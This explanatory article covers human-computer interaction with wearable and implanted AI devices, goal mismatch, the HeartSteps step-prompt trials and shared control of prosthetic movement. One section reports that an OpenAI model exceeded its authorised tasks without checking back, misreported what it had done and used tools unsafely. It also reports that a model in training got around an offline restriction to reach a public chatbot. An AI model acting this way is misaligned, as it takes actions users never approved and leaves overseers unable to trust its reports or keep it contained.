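# Human-computer interaction with wearable and implanted AI systems

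## What changes when a computer is worn or implanted?

Human-computer interaction studies how people use computers and how to design computers for them. For most of the field's history, people used computers on a desk or in the hand. Wearable and implanted AI systems are on or inside the body. They include glasses with a camera and a voice assistant, recorders that clip to a shirt, electrodes on the forearm that make muscles contract, and implants that use brain activity to produce speech or close a hand. Their software interprets sensor data, often with machine learning, and many of these systems then act without waiting for an instruction.

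Goal mismatch is an old problem that becomes more serious when a computer is worn or implanted. It is a difference between what engineers build or train a system to achieve and what its user wants. The term does not imply that the machine has desires. For example, a fitness band that counts steps towards a daily target has a goal mismatch with an owner who is ill and ought to stay in bed. On a phone, the owner can usually deal with such a mismatch by swiping. A device that moves an arm or paces a heart can do more harm before anyone notices, and the user may have fewer ways to stop it.

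### Where the usual model fails

Most software follows what Mueller, Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges around Designing Computers' Control Over Our Bodies*, call the controller-responder model, in which the user commands and the computer executes. The user starts with a goal, forms an intention, chooses an action, carries it out, perceives what has changed and compares the change with the goal. If the result is wrong, the user tries again. Chatbots still work this way, with users revising their prompts after disappointing answers, but Mueller and colleagues doubt that this method would be feasible in a setting like driving.

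A device that senses all day doesn't have to wait for a command. In *Embodied AI Agents* (2025), Fung, Bachrach and colleagues at Meta, which sells AI glasses, describe assistants that would infer a wearer's goals from what the wearer sees and hears. They want these assistants to show "machine initiative" rather than only react to prompts. Such an assistant would act on its estimate of what the wearer would have told it to do.

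Some implants can act before the user consciously gives a command. Nancy Smith, who was paralysed from the neck down in a car crash, played an on-screen piano by imagining the keystrokes while an implant recorded her brain activity. Software trained on her signals detected her intention to play hundreds of milliseconds before she consciously tried to, according to the trial's leader, Richard Andersen, in Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People’s Privacy?* Smith felt as though the keys were hitting themselves.

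In a case like hers, two loops run at once. The person perceives and acts, the device senses and acts, and both affect something they share, such as the position of a cursor or a hand. Either side can misread the other. The controller-responder model includes only one of the loops, so it can't describe a disagreement between them.

### Five kinds of device

These devices can be sorted by what they do, starting with those that do least to the body. The simplest ones make recordings. Plaud's NotePin S, for example, is a small microphone that clips to clothing and records nearby conversations, which an app then transcribes and summarises.

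Other devices give advice, such as Amazon's Bee, a wristband that listens to its wearer's conversations and sends reminders and suggestions through an app. The CNN reporter Lisa Eadicicco wore one for several months, along with a Plaud recorder and Meta's glasses, and describes the experience in *AI devices that see, listen and record*. During a board game with friends, she mentioned that she would move house in the autumn. Bee reminded her to book movers, which was useful. It also told her that the move seemed to be causing anxiety about "stability", which she had not felt, and suggested that she photograph a beloved corner of her flat. All of this was unsolicited and came from the same overheard remark. Amazon replied that insights can be less precise early on and that users can mark them as inaccurate.

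Other devices complete an action the user has begun. One example is NEO, a brain-computer interface (BCI) made by the Shanghai company Neuracle. A BCI turns recorded brain activity into commands, movement or speech. NEO's eight electrodes rest on the dura mater, the membrane around the brain, according to IBTimes UK's *China Beats Elon Musk*. When a paralysed user tries to grasp something, software decodes the attempt and an air-driven glove closes the hand. In some systems, an AI also estimates what the user is aiming at and uses that to help direct the movement, which engineers call shared autonomy.

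Some devices also guide the user's body through movements calculated by a computer. *Next Steps in Human-Computer Integration* (Mueller, Lopes and colleagues, 2020) discusses Muscle-Plotter, a research system that uses electrical muscle stimulation (EMS), which passes current through electrodes on the skin to make muscles contract. For example, when a user sketches a car, the system calculates how air would flow around it. It then stimulates the muscles that turn the wrist, so that the user's hand draws the streamlines even if the user knows no aerodynamics.

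The last kind regulates an organ. A pacemaker detects the heart's electrical activity through a wire and sends a small pulse when a beat fails to arrive. It is a closed-loop device, which means it senses the body and adjusts its own action in response, without a command each time. Automated insulin pumps work the same way, as does adaptive deep brain stimulation, which delivers current to deep brain tissue through implanted electrodes and varies it according to the signals they record.

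This sorting is rough. NEO's glove and Muscle-Plotter both move the user's body, but they differ in where the plan for the movement comes from.

### Five differences from a phone

Phones already log searches, locations and exercise, but wearables can record much more. A phone in a pocket films nothing, whereas the Looki L1, a wearable that Storyboard18 described from the Consumer Electronics Show in January 2026, continuously captures its wearer's point of view, including bystanders. At the same show, the Chinese start-up iBuddi presented a medallion meant to react only to important moments instead of recording everything. It presumably still has to keep a sensor running constantly to detect those moments.

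A phone mostly influences people who are looking at it. A worn device can also influence people who are barely paying attention to it, through a tap on the wrist or a slight push at a joint. In their 2020 paper, Mueller and colleagues argue that interaction just below the user's awareness, or just before the user forms an intention, has little direct precedent, even among medical devices and prostheses. For devices that record or advise, this still looks like a difference of degree from phones, because the timing of phone notifications also affects people who give it no thought. Implants go further than wearables. Scientific American reports that, in unpublished work, researchers at the brain-computer interface company Synchron found a brain signal that occurs just before a user selects the wrong option on a screen, and slightly before the user is aware of the mistake. Software could use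 that signal to correct the error at once, but it would then be acting for users who did not yet know that anything needed correcting.

A worn or implanted computer can sometimes move its user's body, whereas a phone can only give directions such as "turn left". In their 2026 paper, Mueller and colleagues imagine an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn over the limbs, whose wearer bends to lift a child gently. The software mistakes the movement for part of a workout and adds force, with no prompt that would let the wearer stop it first. Users who distrust an electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) system may resist it by tensing their muscles, which makes it harder for the computer to move them.

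How hard a device is to remove depends on how deep it sits. Users can take glasses off, and Eadicicco's gadgets spent much of their time in a backpack or desk drawer. The 2020 paper arranges more closely integrated devices by depth. Users can peel off electronics that stick to the skin. Piercing-like devices, which run from outside the skin to inside it, come out by hand or by surgery, and anything implanted under the skin or deeper stays until a surgeon removes it. An ingested sensor leaves the body on its own in about a day. Ease of removal also depends on the user, since a person with little hand function may need help to take off even a glove.

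Makers already keep some control over phones after they are sold, because phones depend on software updates and distant servers. The stakes are higher with a deep implant. Makers and clinicians maintain it through surgery or wireless updates, so someone other than the user keeps access to a working part of the user's body. The 2020 paper suggests that regulation may be necessary to let third parties support in-body devices whose manufacturer has failed.

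### From symbiosis to integration

The idea of a partnership closer than command and response is older than the personal computer. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider used "symbiosis" in its biological sense, which *Homo Cyberneticus* (Rekimoto, 2019) quotes him as defining as "living together in intimate association, or even close union, of two dissimilar organisms". Licklider expected humans and machines to depend on each other, but according to *Synthetic Expertise* (2022), he gave the machine the preparatory work and left the thinking to the human. In 1962, Douglas Engelbart, best known for the computer mouse, treated a person together with language, tools, methods and training as a single system, in which the tools did none of the high-level thinking. An assistant that works out what its wearer wants does some of the thinking that Licklider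 and Engelbart left to the human.

The research programme that took up these ideas is called human-computer integration. Its agenda came from a five-day workshop of 29 experts and was presented in 2020 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. The experts proposed studying how people and computers are integrated rather than how they interact, so that a person in an exoskeleton is analysed as one assemblage. They were most interested in two forms of integration, symbiosis and fusion. In symbiosis, people and digital systems share agency and work towards common or complementary goals. In fusion, a device extends the body as the user experiences it, or the body extends the device, and control can lie almost anywhere between them. Muscle-Plotter is an example.

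Mueller and colleagues excluded the pacemaker from their 2020 definition because, in their view, it gives its user neither an interface nor any agency. That fits their subject, which was interaction design. It is an odd choice for anyone concerned with goal mismatch, because a mismatch would be hardest to notice in a device that its user can neither inspect nor instruct.

### The 2026 workshop on control over bodies

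Six years later, 24 experts met for a second workshop, which lasted five days and addressed the narrower question of what happens when the computer controls the body. Each presented their own research and the difficulties they had encountered, and the group collected 118 challenges. Small groups clustered these and kept the ones that seemed distinctive to bodily control, critical to progress, still unaddressed and solvable within a decade. The workshop's paper, presented at CHI 2026, sorts the remaining challenges under technology, design, ethics and users.

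The participants noticed that they were describing control from three perspectives. An exoskeleton that helps someone walk after an injury illustrates all three. The interaction-oriented perspective comes from control engineering and concerns precision and timing, such as whether the motor pushed at the right point in the step. The goal-oriented perspective concerns the purpose of walking. The paper gives the case of a user who asks for help with walking when the system's assessment is that this person, being overweight, should walk unaided. The embodied-experiential perspective concerns what it is like to be moved, and whose body the designers had in mind. Exoskeletons often assume a standard gait and symmetrical limbs, and for a user who has neither, the assistance can be uncomfortable or even harmful. A device may do well from the first perspective and badly from the other two, so engineering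 tests alone are not a good basis for judging it.

From the embodied-experiential perspective the paper derives four dimensions of control, any of which can shift while the device is in use:

- Agency is the degree to which users have control of the body, or perceive that they have it.
- Directness concerns whether the control is explicit or implicit.
- Initiation concerns who starts a change in control.
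- Transparency concerns whether the control is visible or invisible to the user.

Under this scheme, agency in NEO is split between the user, who decides when to grasp, and the glove, which supplies the force that closes the fingers. The control is explicit, since the user can watch and perhaps feel the hand close. Who initiates the movement depends on the decoder. The user does when the decoder correctly detects an attempt to grasp, but the device would if it misclassified other brain activity as an attempt. Transparency is mixed, because the user can see the glove move but cannot see the decoding. If the hand stays open, the user cannot easily tell whether the signal was weak or misread. Bee is almost the opposite, because its influence is implicit, the device initiates it, and the inference behind a suggestion is hidden.

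The example shows a weakness in the definition of agency, which covers having control "or" perceiving control, even though a person can have one without the other. Smith's intentions caused the notes she heard, yet she did not feel that she was playing them. The feeling of having caused an action oneself is usually called the sense of agency, and a useful description of a device has to report it separately from what caused the action. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge the difference when they note that a computer may control a body without the user being aware of it, but their list has only one entry for both control and the perception of control.

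All of this is expert judgement, so the four dimensions are best taken as a checklist of questions to ask about a device. The paper gives no scale for any of them, and it lists instruments for measuring perceived control in real time as future work. It also acknowledges limits in its workshop method. Participation was by invitation, which limited it to people the organisers knew or could find online. People with a less "positive mindset" might have widened the discussion, and group editing of a shared document may have diluted dissent. According to the paper, no definitive validation exists for this kind of workshop. It proposes a test in which some research teams would work with the list of challenges and others without it. The 2020 agenda offers little independent support, since five researchers contributed to both papers.

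### On sale and in trials at the end of 2026

Recorders and advisers are ordinary consumer goods. Eadicicco reports that Meta sells its AI glasses in the millions. Samsung's rival glasses, built around Google's Gemini assistant, start at $395 and, according to T3's *Samsung finally announces prices and dates for its Ray-Ban-rivalling smart glasses*, go on general sale on 10 December in the United States and South Korea only. A wearer can look at a landmark and ask what it is, or have a meeting's whiteboard summarised, as Business Today's *Samsung brings Gemini AI powered smart glasses* explains. A light shows when the glasses are recording, and the camera stops working if someone covers the light, but bystanders have still objected to these products.

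The market for pins and pendants is less settled. Humane's AI Pin came out in early 2024 to poor reviews and was off the market about a year later. Amazon then entered the market by buying Bee, and Meta by buying the device maker Limitless. OpenAI says it is developing a family of hardware devices.

Devices that move the body are found mostly in clinics and workplaces. Muscle stimulators are used in physical therapy, and exoskeletons help patients walk after surgery and help warehouse workers lift. Pacemakers and insulin pumps have long been part of routine medicine.

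Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) changed most during the year. In November 2025, Scientific American reported that no implanted BCI had approval for general clinical use, and that roughly 90 people had received one over two decades to control assistive technology. China's regulator then approved an implanted BCI, NEO, in March 2026. The approval covers only patients aged 18 to 60 who have certain injuries to the spinal cord in the neck, were diagnosed at least a year earlier, and cannot grasp but keep some use of the upper arm, according to ECNS's *China approves world's first invasive BCI medical device* (2026). By July, a patient in Shanghai had become the first person to receive a commercially approved BCI implant, according to China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026).

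The evidence for NEO is encouraging but comes from few patients. Qazinform's *China greenlights world’s first invasive brain implant*, relaying the Chinese state agency Xinhua, reports 36 procedures, four in feasibility trials and 32 in a multi-centre trial, and says that every patient's grasp improved to some degree. The report mentions no comparison group, and training alone might account for part of the gain, since the patients also trained in sessions of two and a half hours several times a week, according to IBTimes UK. A second Chinese implant for hand movement, from NeuroXess, entered a fast-track review in July, according to Qi (2026), in *China’s first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*.

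American implants remain experimental. In late November Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given it permission to run a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application for approval. Its participants will have ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. A surgical robot inserts flexible threads carrying electrodes into the brain itself, and software turns the signals into commands for a computer. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the company says it has had more than 30 participants so far and calls the trial the first of its kind in the country. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, points out that permission to run a trial is a long way from approval of the implant. Neuralink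 has not said how many people will take part or for how long.

Paradromics, a Texas company whose implant aims to restore speech, is at an earlier stage. Surgeons at the University of Michigan implanted the device long-term for the first time in June 2026, and Paradromics (2026) says that the recipient now talks through a synthesised voice, sends text messages and makes phone calls. Until October, the study accepted only people who lived within four hours' drive of one of its three sites; the FDA has since let the company recruit across the United States.

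## How can such a device come to pursue goals its user does not share?

Suppose a wristband prompts its owner to go for a walk at ten in the evening, and she does not want to. The prompt could have any of five causes, which call for different remedies.

The band's software may be optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real aim. Its designers wanted healthier owners but could measure only steps, and a late walk adds steps even when the owner loses sleep because of it. The remedy is to choose a measure closer to the aim and to keep checking that the two remain correlated.

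The software may instead have misjudged what the owner intends, for example by mistaking a trip to the kitchen for the start of a walk. Its goal can still be a good one in that case. Better sensors would help, as would asking the owner first, although a device that moves a limb may not have time to ask.

Third, the prompt might serve someone else's aim. The company behind the band might earn more when owners open its app, which an evening prompt gets them to do. An insurer might want fewer claims, or a clinician might want a complete set of readings. Better sensing could make this mismatch worse, because the band could then send prompts when the owner was most likely to open the app. Changing the company's aim requires disclosure, contracts or law.

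The owner's wishes may also conflict with each other. In January she asked for a prompt every evening, and tonight she would rather stay on the sofa. The software has identified both wishes correctly, and more data about tonight will not settle which should prevail. She has to settle that herself, ideally in advance, by deciding how far an earlier instruction binds her and how she can cancel it.

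Finally, an attacker who has broken into the maker's servers might have sent the prompt. A well-chosen goal does not protect against this. The remedies are computer security measures, such as checking who issued a command and fixing flaws quickly.

These causes can overlap, especially the proxy and the company's own aims, because the company usually chooses the proxy. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the company would do if it learned that the proxy no longer served the owner's interests. The company would want to replace the proxy if it was an honest mistake, but not if the aim was to get people to open the app.

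### Randomised prompts in HeartSteps

Proxies are probably the easiest of the five to study, because researchers can randomise prompts and count the steps that follow. The HeartSteps project has done this for about a decade with a phone app, paired with a wrist tracker, that encourages sedentary people to walk more. Its developers include Predrag Klasnja of the University of Michigan and Susan Murphy of Harvard. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) counts four HeartSteps trials since 2015.

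The trials use micro-randomisation, which randomly assigns the same person at every moment when the app could send something, instead of assigning them once to a treatment or comparison group as an ordinary trial does. In the first HeartSteps trial there were five such moments a day for 42 days, or 210 per person. According to *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024), the app sent a suggestion to walk for a few minutes with probability 0.3, a suggestion to get up and move briefly with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4. It sent nothing if the person was driving, already walking or offline.

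Because prompts go to random people at random times, researchers can measure their effect by comparing the half-hours after a prompt with the half-hours when no prompt was sent. They can also compare early weeks with late ones to see whether the effect changes.

*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reports on a six-week study of 44 adults. At the start, a walking suggestion added 271 steps to the next half hour, more than doubling the count. Averaged over the six weeks, it added 59. Suggestions to get up and move had no detectable effect. With both types pooled, a prompt added 35 steps to an average of 253, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). A company that tested the walking suggestions for only a few days could have estimated their effect at more than four times the six-week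 average.

The trial shows that the effect faded, but the reason is less clear. People may have grown used to the prompts, or the novelty of taking part in a study may have worn off. The difference matters because sending fewer prompts would help only if the prompts themselves caused the decline. A later analysis by the HeartSteps team gives some support to that explanation, since people who had recently received many prompts appeared to respond less to the next one.

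### A schedule that wins for three weeks

A hypothetical example shows how this can mislead an algorithm. Policy A sends five prompts a day and Policy B sends two. Each prompt adds 200 steps at first, but the effect fades faster when prompts are frequent, shrinking by 30% a week under A and 4% a week under B.

| Week | Steps added that week, A | Steps added that week, B | Running total, A | Running total, B |
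|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 2,800 | 7,000 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 3,430 | 2,580 | 15,330 | 8,068 |
| 4 | 2,401 | 2,477 | 17,731 | 10,546 |
| 10 | 282 | 1,939 | 22,674 | 23,462 |
| 12 | 138 | 1,787 | 23,010 | 27,110 |

A does better in each of the first three weeks, but B does better from the fourth week on and passes A's running total in the tenth. Over twelve weeks, B gains about 27,100 steps and A about 23,000.

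An algorithm whose reward is the number of steps in the next half hour would nevertheless choose A. At each decision it compares sending a prompt with not sending one, and sending always adds steps, about four even in week twelve under A. The reward does not account for how earlier prompts weakened the later ones.

Cutting back later would not undo the harm unless people became responsive to prompts again. After three weeks of A, each prompt adds only about 69 steps. If the owner then switched to two prompts a day, and the effect kept shrinking by 4% a week from there, the twelve-week total would be about 22,700 extra steps, slightly less than if she had stayed with A.

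Which policy comes out ahead also depends on how long steps are counted. At six weeks, the length of the first HeartSteps trial, A leads by about 20,600 steps to 15,200. Even a careful six-week trial would therefore have led to the wrong choice of policy for anyone who planned to wear the band for a season.

### How the algorithm allows for habituation

*Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) presents the learning algorithm for the second version of the HeartSteps app, which was designed with this problem in mind. The algorithm uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. Here, the algorithm either sends a walking suggestion or sends nothing. The reward is the logarithm of the number of steps in the following 30 minutes, so going from 100 steps to 200 raises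 the reward as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

That reward covers only the next half hour, so Liao and colleagues added a correction for later harm. It works in three steps.

The algorithm keeps a running score, called the dosage, of how many prompts the person has had lately. At each decision time, it multiplies the old score by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent anything since the previous decision time. With five decision times a day, a prompt loses half its weight in a little under three days.

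Second, the algorithm estimates every night how much one more prompt would reduce future rewards at each dosage level. It uses a simple model in which prompts affect the future only by raising the dosage, because a more complex model would need more data than one person can supply before losing interest.

Third, at each decision time, the algorithm calculates the probability that the immediate gain from a prompt exceeds this future loss, given factors such as the person's location and recent app use. It then sends the prompt with that probability. If the future loss were zero, the algorithm would optimize only for the next half hour, like the one in the invented example.

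The probability of a prompt always stays between 0.1 and 0.8. These limits keep the algorithm learning and let researchers analyse the data properly after the study. As a result, someone who gains nothing from the prompts will still get one about every two days. This is a mild case of another party's aim being built into a device, though study volunteers can reasonably be asked to accept it.

Liao and colleagues tested the design on simulated users modelled on 37 people from the first trial. For 29 of the 37, it achieved a higher total reward than a standard algorithm that accounts only for immediate reward. The new algorithm was also less sensitive to errors in its model of how much people walk without prompts, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from allowing for habituation.

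After the first eight real users, Liao and colleagues concluded that the correction reacted too slowly and set about revising it. One user responded strongly to the prompts, received many, and began to respond less around 10 July, but the algorithm did not really start to reduce its prompting until 16 July. Another user gained nothing from the prompts, yet the probability of sending one stayed between 0.2 and 0.4. Seven of the eight took more steps after decision times than in the week before the prompts began, and the average increase across all eight was 125 steps. That is only a before-and-after comparison, and other features of the app might have contributed. The trial went on to include 91 users, and *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses it to develop a resampling method for checking whether the algorithm really adapted to individuals.

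An algorithm that reacts faster gives up some reward, because it can learn whether prompts still work only by sometimes sending them and sometimes withholding them. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) derives the minimum regret, which is the reward lost compared with always taking the best action. If the effect of a prompt never changed, halving the uncertainty about it would roughly quadruple the regret from testing. If the effect drifts steadily, old observations go out of date, and halving the uncertainty multiplies the regret by roughly eight. This holds even if prompting is the better choice throughout. A device that tracks its user's habituation closely therefore has to use some of the user's time for experiments.

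### Do the extra steps last?

HeartSteps was meant to help people form a lasting habit, and the half-hour step count was useful only insofar as it led to one. Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Causal Mediation Analysis for Intensive Longitudinal Data*, tested this link with data from the 37 people, asking whether a prompt in the first five weeks raised daily steps in the sixth, and how much of any increase came through the extra steps in the half hour after the prompt.

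On average, sending a prompt rather than none raised daily steps in week six by about 25 through that route. The 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to 53, so the data are just compatible with no effect. Qian also estimated the effect through all other routes, for example when a prompt makes someone think about exercise but not get up at once. He gives this effect as 72 steps in the text and 31.8 in the table. The table is probably right, because the interval, from −110 to 174, is centred on 32. The 72 looks like the standard error copied by mistake. Either way, the estimate is too imprecise to tell whether these other routes helped or harmed.

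Timing made a clearer difference. The part of the effect that came through immediate extra steps was about 73 steps for prompts at the very start (interval 26 to 120) and declined for later prompts. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025), which analyses the same trial, also suggests that early prompts may matter most for activity in the final week. Qian recommends prompting intensively at first, then more lightly and at well-chosen times.

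That advice is compatible with the invented example, in which heavy early prompting causes the harm, because Qian's method estimates the effect of changing a single prompt while the rest of the schedule stays as it was in the trial. It does not compare five prompts a day with two, so an early prompt could be more valuable than any later one and five a day could still be too many. Participants were also still receiving prompts in week six, so the analysis does not show what effect would have remained after the prompts stopped.

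### Replacing the step count

The HeartSteps team has since decided to change what its algorithm optimises. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* that the second version optimised step counts, but recent evidence ties long-term activity more closely to how people feel about being active. The next version will therefore aim to improve those feelings and will pair walking suggestions with something pleasant. The designers noticed that step counts were an imperfect proxy for their aim and replaced them.

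*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm built on this idea for a trial called ADAPT, due to begin in autumn 2026. In the trial, 75 people are due to use it for 36 weeks, six times as long as the first HeartSteps trial. The algorithm can send at most two suggestions a day, from Monday to Saturday. Its reward is a weekly questionnaire score for how the person feels about being physically active.

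A weekly score makes learning harder, since twelve decisions share one reward and the algorithm must work out which of them helped. Liu and colleagues deal with this by giving the algorithm a diagram, drawn by experts, of what affects what. In the diagram, a suggestion can make people look forward to activity and walk more, which improves the score at the end of the week. It can also annoy them, so that they open the app less, leave the tracker off or skip surveys, and come to find the suggestions less useful, which lowers the score a week or more later. The algorithm accounts for both effects, so a suggestion that helps today can still count as a bad choice.

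Participants can also switch the suggestions off for a while, during which the algorithm cannot send any. The design puts a participant's wish for quiet ahead of their earlier wish to become fitter when the two conflict.

The new target is still an imperfect proxy. A person might come to feel better about exercise without doing more of it. People also skip questionnaires, and the algorithm then uses its own estimate of the score as the reward. That estimate depends partly on how many steps the person took in the four hours after each decision, so the step count affects the reward again when the person stops answering. The algorithm treats a skipped survey as a sign of burden, but the formula that turns such signs into an estimate of usefulness comes from an earlier trial and stays fixed, so it cannot adjust to the fact that one person skips surveys out of irritation and another because of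 a busy week.

People who drop out are a problem for this line of research because they may be the ones whom the prompts annoyed most. Gazi and colleagues advise researchers who build simulated users to keep disengaged participants in the data, though this isn't always practical. *A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* (2025) draws on a year-long HeartSteps trial in Southern California, but its model needed fairly complete records and covers only ten participants, each missing less than 40% of key data. A model built from people who kept using the app may underestimate how quickly others give up.

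Designers could also choose a worse target. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical problems in the field, lists later step counts, feelings about activity, and engagement with the app as possible rewards for HeartSteps. Engagement is the riskiest of these because an algorithm can raise it without getting users to walk more. A company that makes money from app use would also be most tempted to choose it.

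### Neuroadaptive overfitting

The same divergence between a short-term measure and a lasting aim could occur in brain-computer interfaces. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, calls it neuroadaptive overfitting. She is concerned with the software that runs on top of the decoder and completes a sentence, smooths a movement or adjusts stimulation. This software can adapt to its user and may learn from whatever is easiest to measure, such as how quickly the user accepts a suggestion or how little effort a task takes.

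In a hypothetical example, a stroke patient relearns to grasp with a powered glove that helps close the hand. The software learns that more help leads to more completed grasps, so it gives more help. The patient completes more grasps each week but makes less effort, and regains less ability to move the hand without the glove. Too much assistance is an established concern in rehabilitation because it can remove the effort and error that learning depends on.

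Nagarajan's definition has two parts, and both must hold:

- Greater or changed assistance improves a short-term measure while worsening a lasting outcome that somebody specified in advance. In her notation, ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0, where P is the short-term measure and G the lasting goal.
- The assistance itself changes over repeated use, in response to the user's brain signals, behaviour or situation, so that it increasingly serves the short-term measure.

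The second part separates neuroadaptive overfitting from two similar problems. A glove that gave too much help from the first day and never changed would be an example of fixed over-assistance. If the help was reasonable but the patient stopped trying, or stopped checking what the device did, the problem would be over-reliance, which is mainly about how the user responds. In neuroadaptive overfitting, the problem is how the assistance adapts. By analogy, Policy A in the walking example is fixed over-assistance if a designer chose five prompts a day. An algorithm that raised the number to five because each prompt earned a reward would meet the second condition.

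These problems need different remedies. A therapist can correct fixed over-assistance by turning the help down. If the software is adapting towards the wrong measure, it may turn the help back up, so the remedy has to change what the software learns from. Over-reliance calls for changes in training or in how the device presents its help.

Nagarajan's paper is a proposal without data. It does not document a patient or device in which neuroadaptive overfitting has occurred, and its thresholds and measures are untested. HeartSteps comes closest among the cases above, but matches only partly. The first trial kept its randomisation fixed, so it cannot meet the second condition. In the pilot of the second version, the algorithm kept prompting a user whose response was falling, but the pilot did not measure whether that user's lasting habits got worse.

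Showing that the condition holds would also be difficult. Many people with brain implants have diseases that progress, so a lasting outcome can get worse even while the assistance is helping. The outcome should therefore be compared with how similar patients would have fared with less assistance. Nagarajan suggests experiments that vary only the assistance while holding the decoded brain signals constant, which separates the effects of assistance from errors in decoding. Nagarajan also suggests withdrawing the assistance to see what the user has retained, which comes closer to measuring the lasting goal.

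Nagarajan allows either the user or a clinician to choose the lasting goal, and she accepts that some users may knowingly prefer speed to fine control. For such a user, losing fine control while typing faster need not be a failure. If the clinician had chosen fine control as the lasting goal, the same result would count as neuroadaptive overfitting. The definition works only once the user and the clinician have agreed on the goal, and no measurement will resolve a disagreement between them.

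### Models that go beyond their instructions

At each decision time, HeartSteps can only send a suggestion or not send one. It can send too many suggestions, but it cannot message the user's doctor. General-purpose AI models that use software tools have far more options, and some have taken actions they did not have permission to take.

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, which relays Reuters, attributes the decision to the same two problems. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*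 adds that the model sometimes used external tools when this was unsafe. These accounts rest on OpenAI's own tests and a Wall Street Journal report, and none gives the frequency of these behaviours.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult, but that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised action. This looks like another proxy problem, because finishing a task is a good proxy for what the user wants only when it doesn't require something the user would have refused.

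OpenAI had intended Astra for ChatGPT and for Codex, its programming tool. Neither the reports nor Nagarajan describes such a case in a worn or implanted device. The risk would be greatest in an assistant worn as glasses or a pendant, if it ran on a general-purpose model and had permission to send messages or spend money. A pacemaker that can only send or withhold a pulse has far fewer ways to exceed its instructions, although it can still act at the wrong moment.

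How quickly someone can intervene also matters. Mint describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model, in training and supposed to work offline, got around a restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. A device moving its wearer's arm would have to stop within a fraction of a second.

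## How do a user and an AI share control of a movement?

A walking prompt leaves the movement to the user, but when software moves a robotic arm or contracts a muscle, the user and the software can both steer at once, so designers have to decide how much control each has. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) divides shared autonomy into estimating what the user intends, planning a movement towards it, and blending that plan with the user's command. The AI has to estimate the goal because some users find it hard or impossible to state one, and because brain signals alone are often too noisy to steer an arm well.

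### From a noisy signal to a probable goal

The software starts with a list of possible goals and a probability for each, which might come from the user's past choices. When a signal arrives, the software updates each probability with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | signal) = P(signal | goal) × P(goal) / P(signal)

P(goal) is the goal's probability before the signal, and P(signal | goal) is how likely the signal would be if the user had that goal. P(signal) is the sum of P(signal | goal) × P(goal) over all the goals on the list, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

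Suppose a user with a robotic arm usually drinks water, so the software gives water a probability of 0.8 and tea 0.2. Today the user wants tea, and the software receives a brain signal that is three times as likely if the user wants tea as if the user wants water. Multiplying each probability by the relative likelihood of the signal gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for water and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for tea. Dividing each product by their total, 1.4, gives water 57% and tea 43%, so water still leads. A second signal of the same strength raises tea's product to 1.8 and its probability to 69%.

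The user therefore has to repeat the signal to depart from habit. If the user had chosen water 99 times out of 100, it would take five such signals to make tea the more likely choice. The signals also have to be independent, because if one burst of electrical noise produced two of them, the software would be counting the same evidence twice.

Relying on habit can still reduce the total number of mistakes. Suppose that each signal points to the right drink 75% of the time, whichever drink the user wants. An arm that followed one signal and ignored habit would be right 75% of the time. An arm that combined one signal with habit would always bring water, because water would still be more likely even after a signal for tea. It would be right 80% of the time, so anyone who compared the two arms by overall accuracy would choose it, even though it would fail whenever the user broke from habit and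 wanted tea. If this arm waited for a second signal, it would be right 86% of the time and would bring tea on 56% of the occasions when the user wanted it.

### Blending the two commands

Once the AI has a likely goal, it plans a movement towards it and combines that movement with the user's. The usual starting point is linear blending, for which *Robot Trajectron V2* cites a 2013 paper by the roboticists Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa:

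command = (1 − a) × user's command + a × AI's command

The value of a runs from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where the AI does.

In the drinks example, the robotic hand might be midway between the two cups after the first signal. The user's command would move it towards the tea at 10 cm per second, while the AI, which still favours water, would move it the other way at the same speed. If a is 0.8, the hand moves towards the water at 6 cm per second (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10). If a is 0.5, the commands cancel out and the hand stays still. If a is 0.3, the hand moves towards the tea at 4 cm per second. After the second signal the AI favours tea too, so a no longer matters, but if a is high, the hand may by then be several centimetres closer to the wrong cup.

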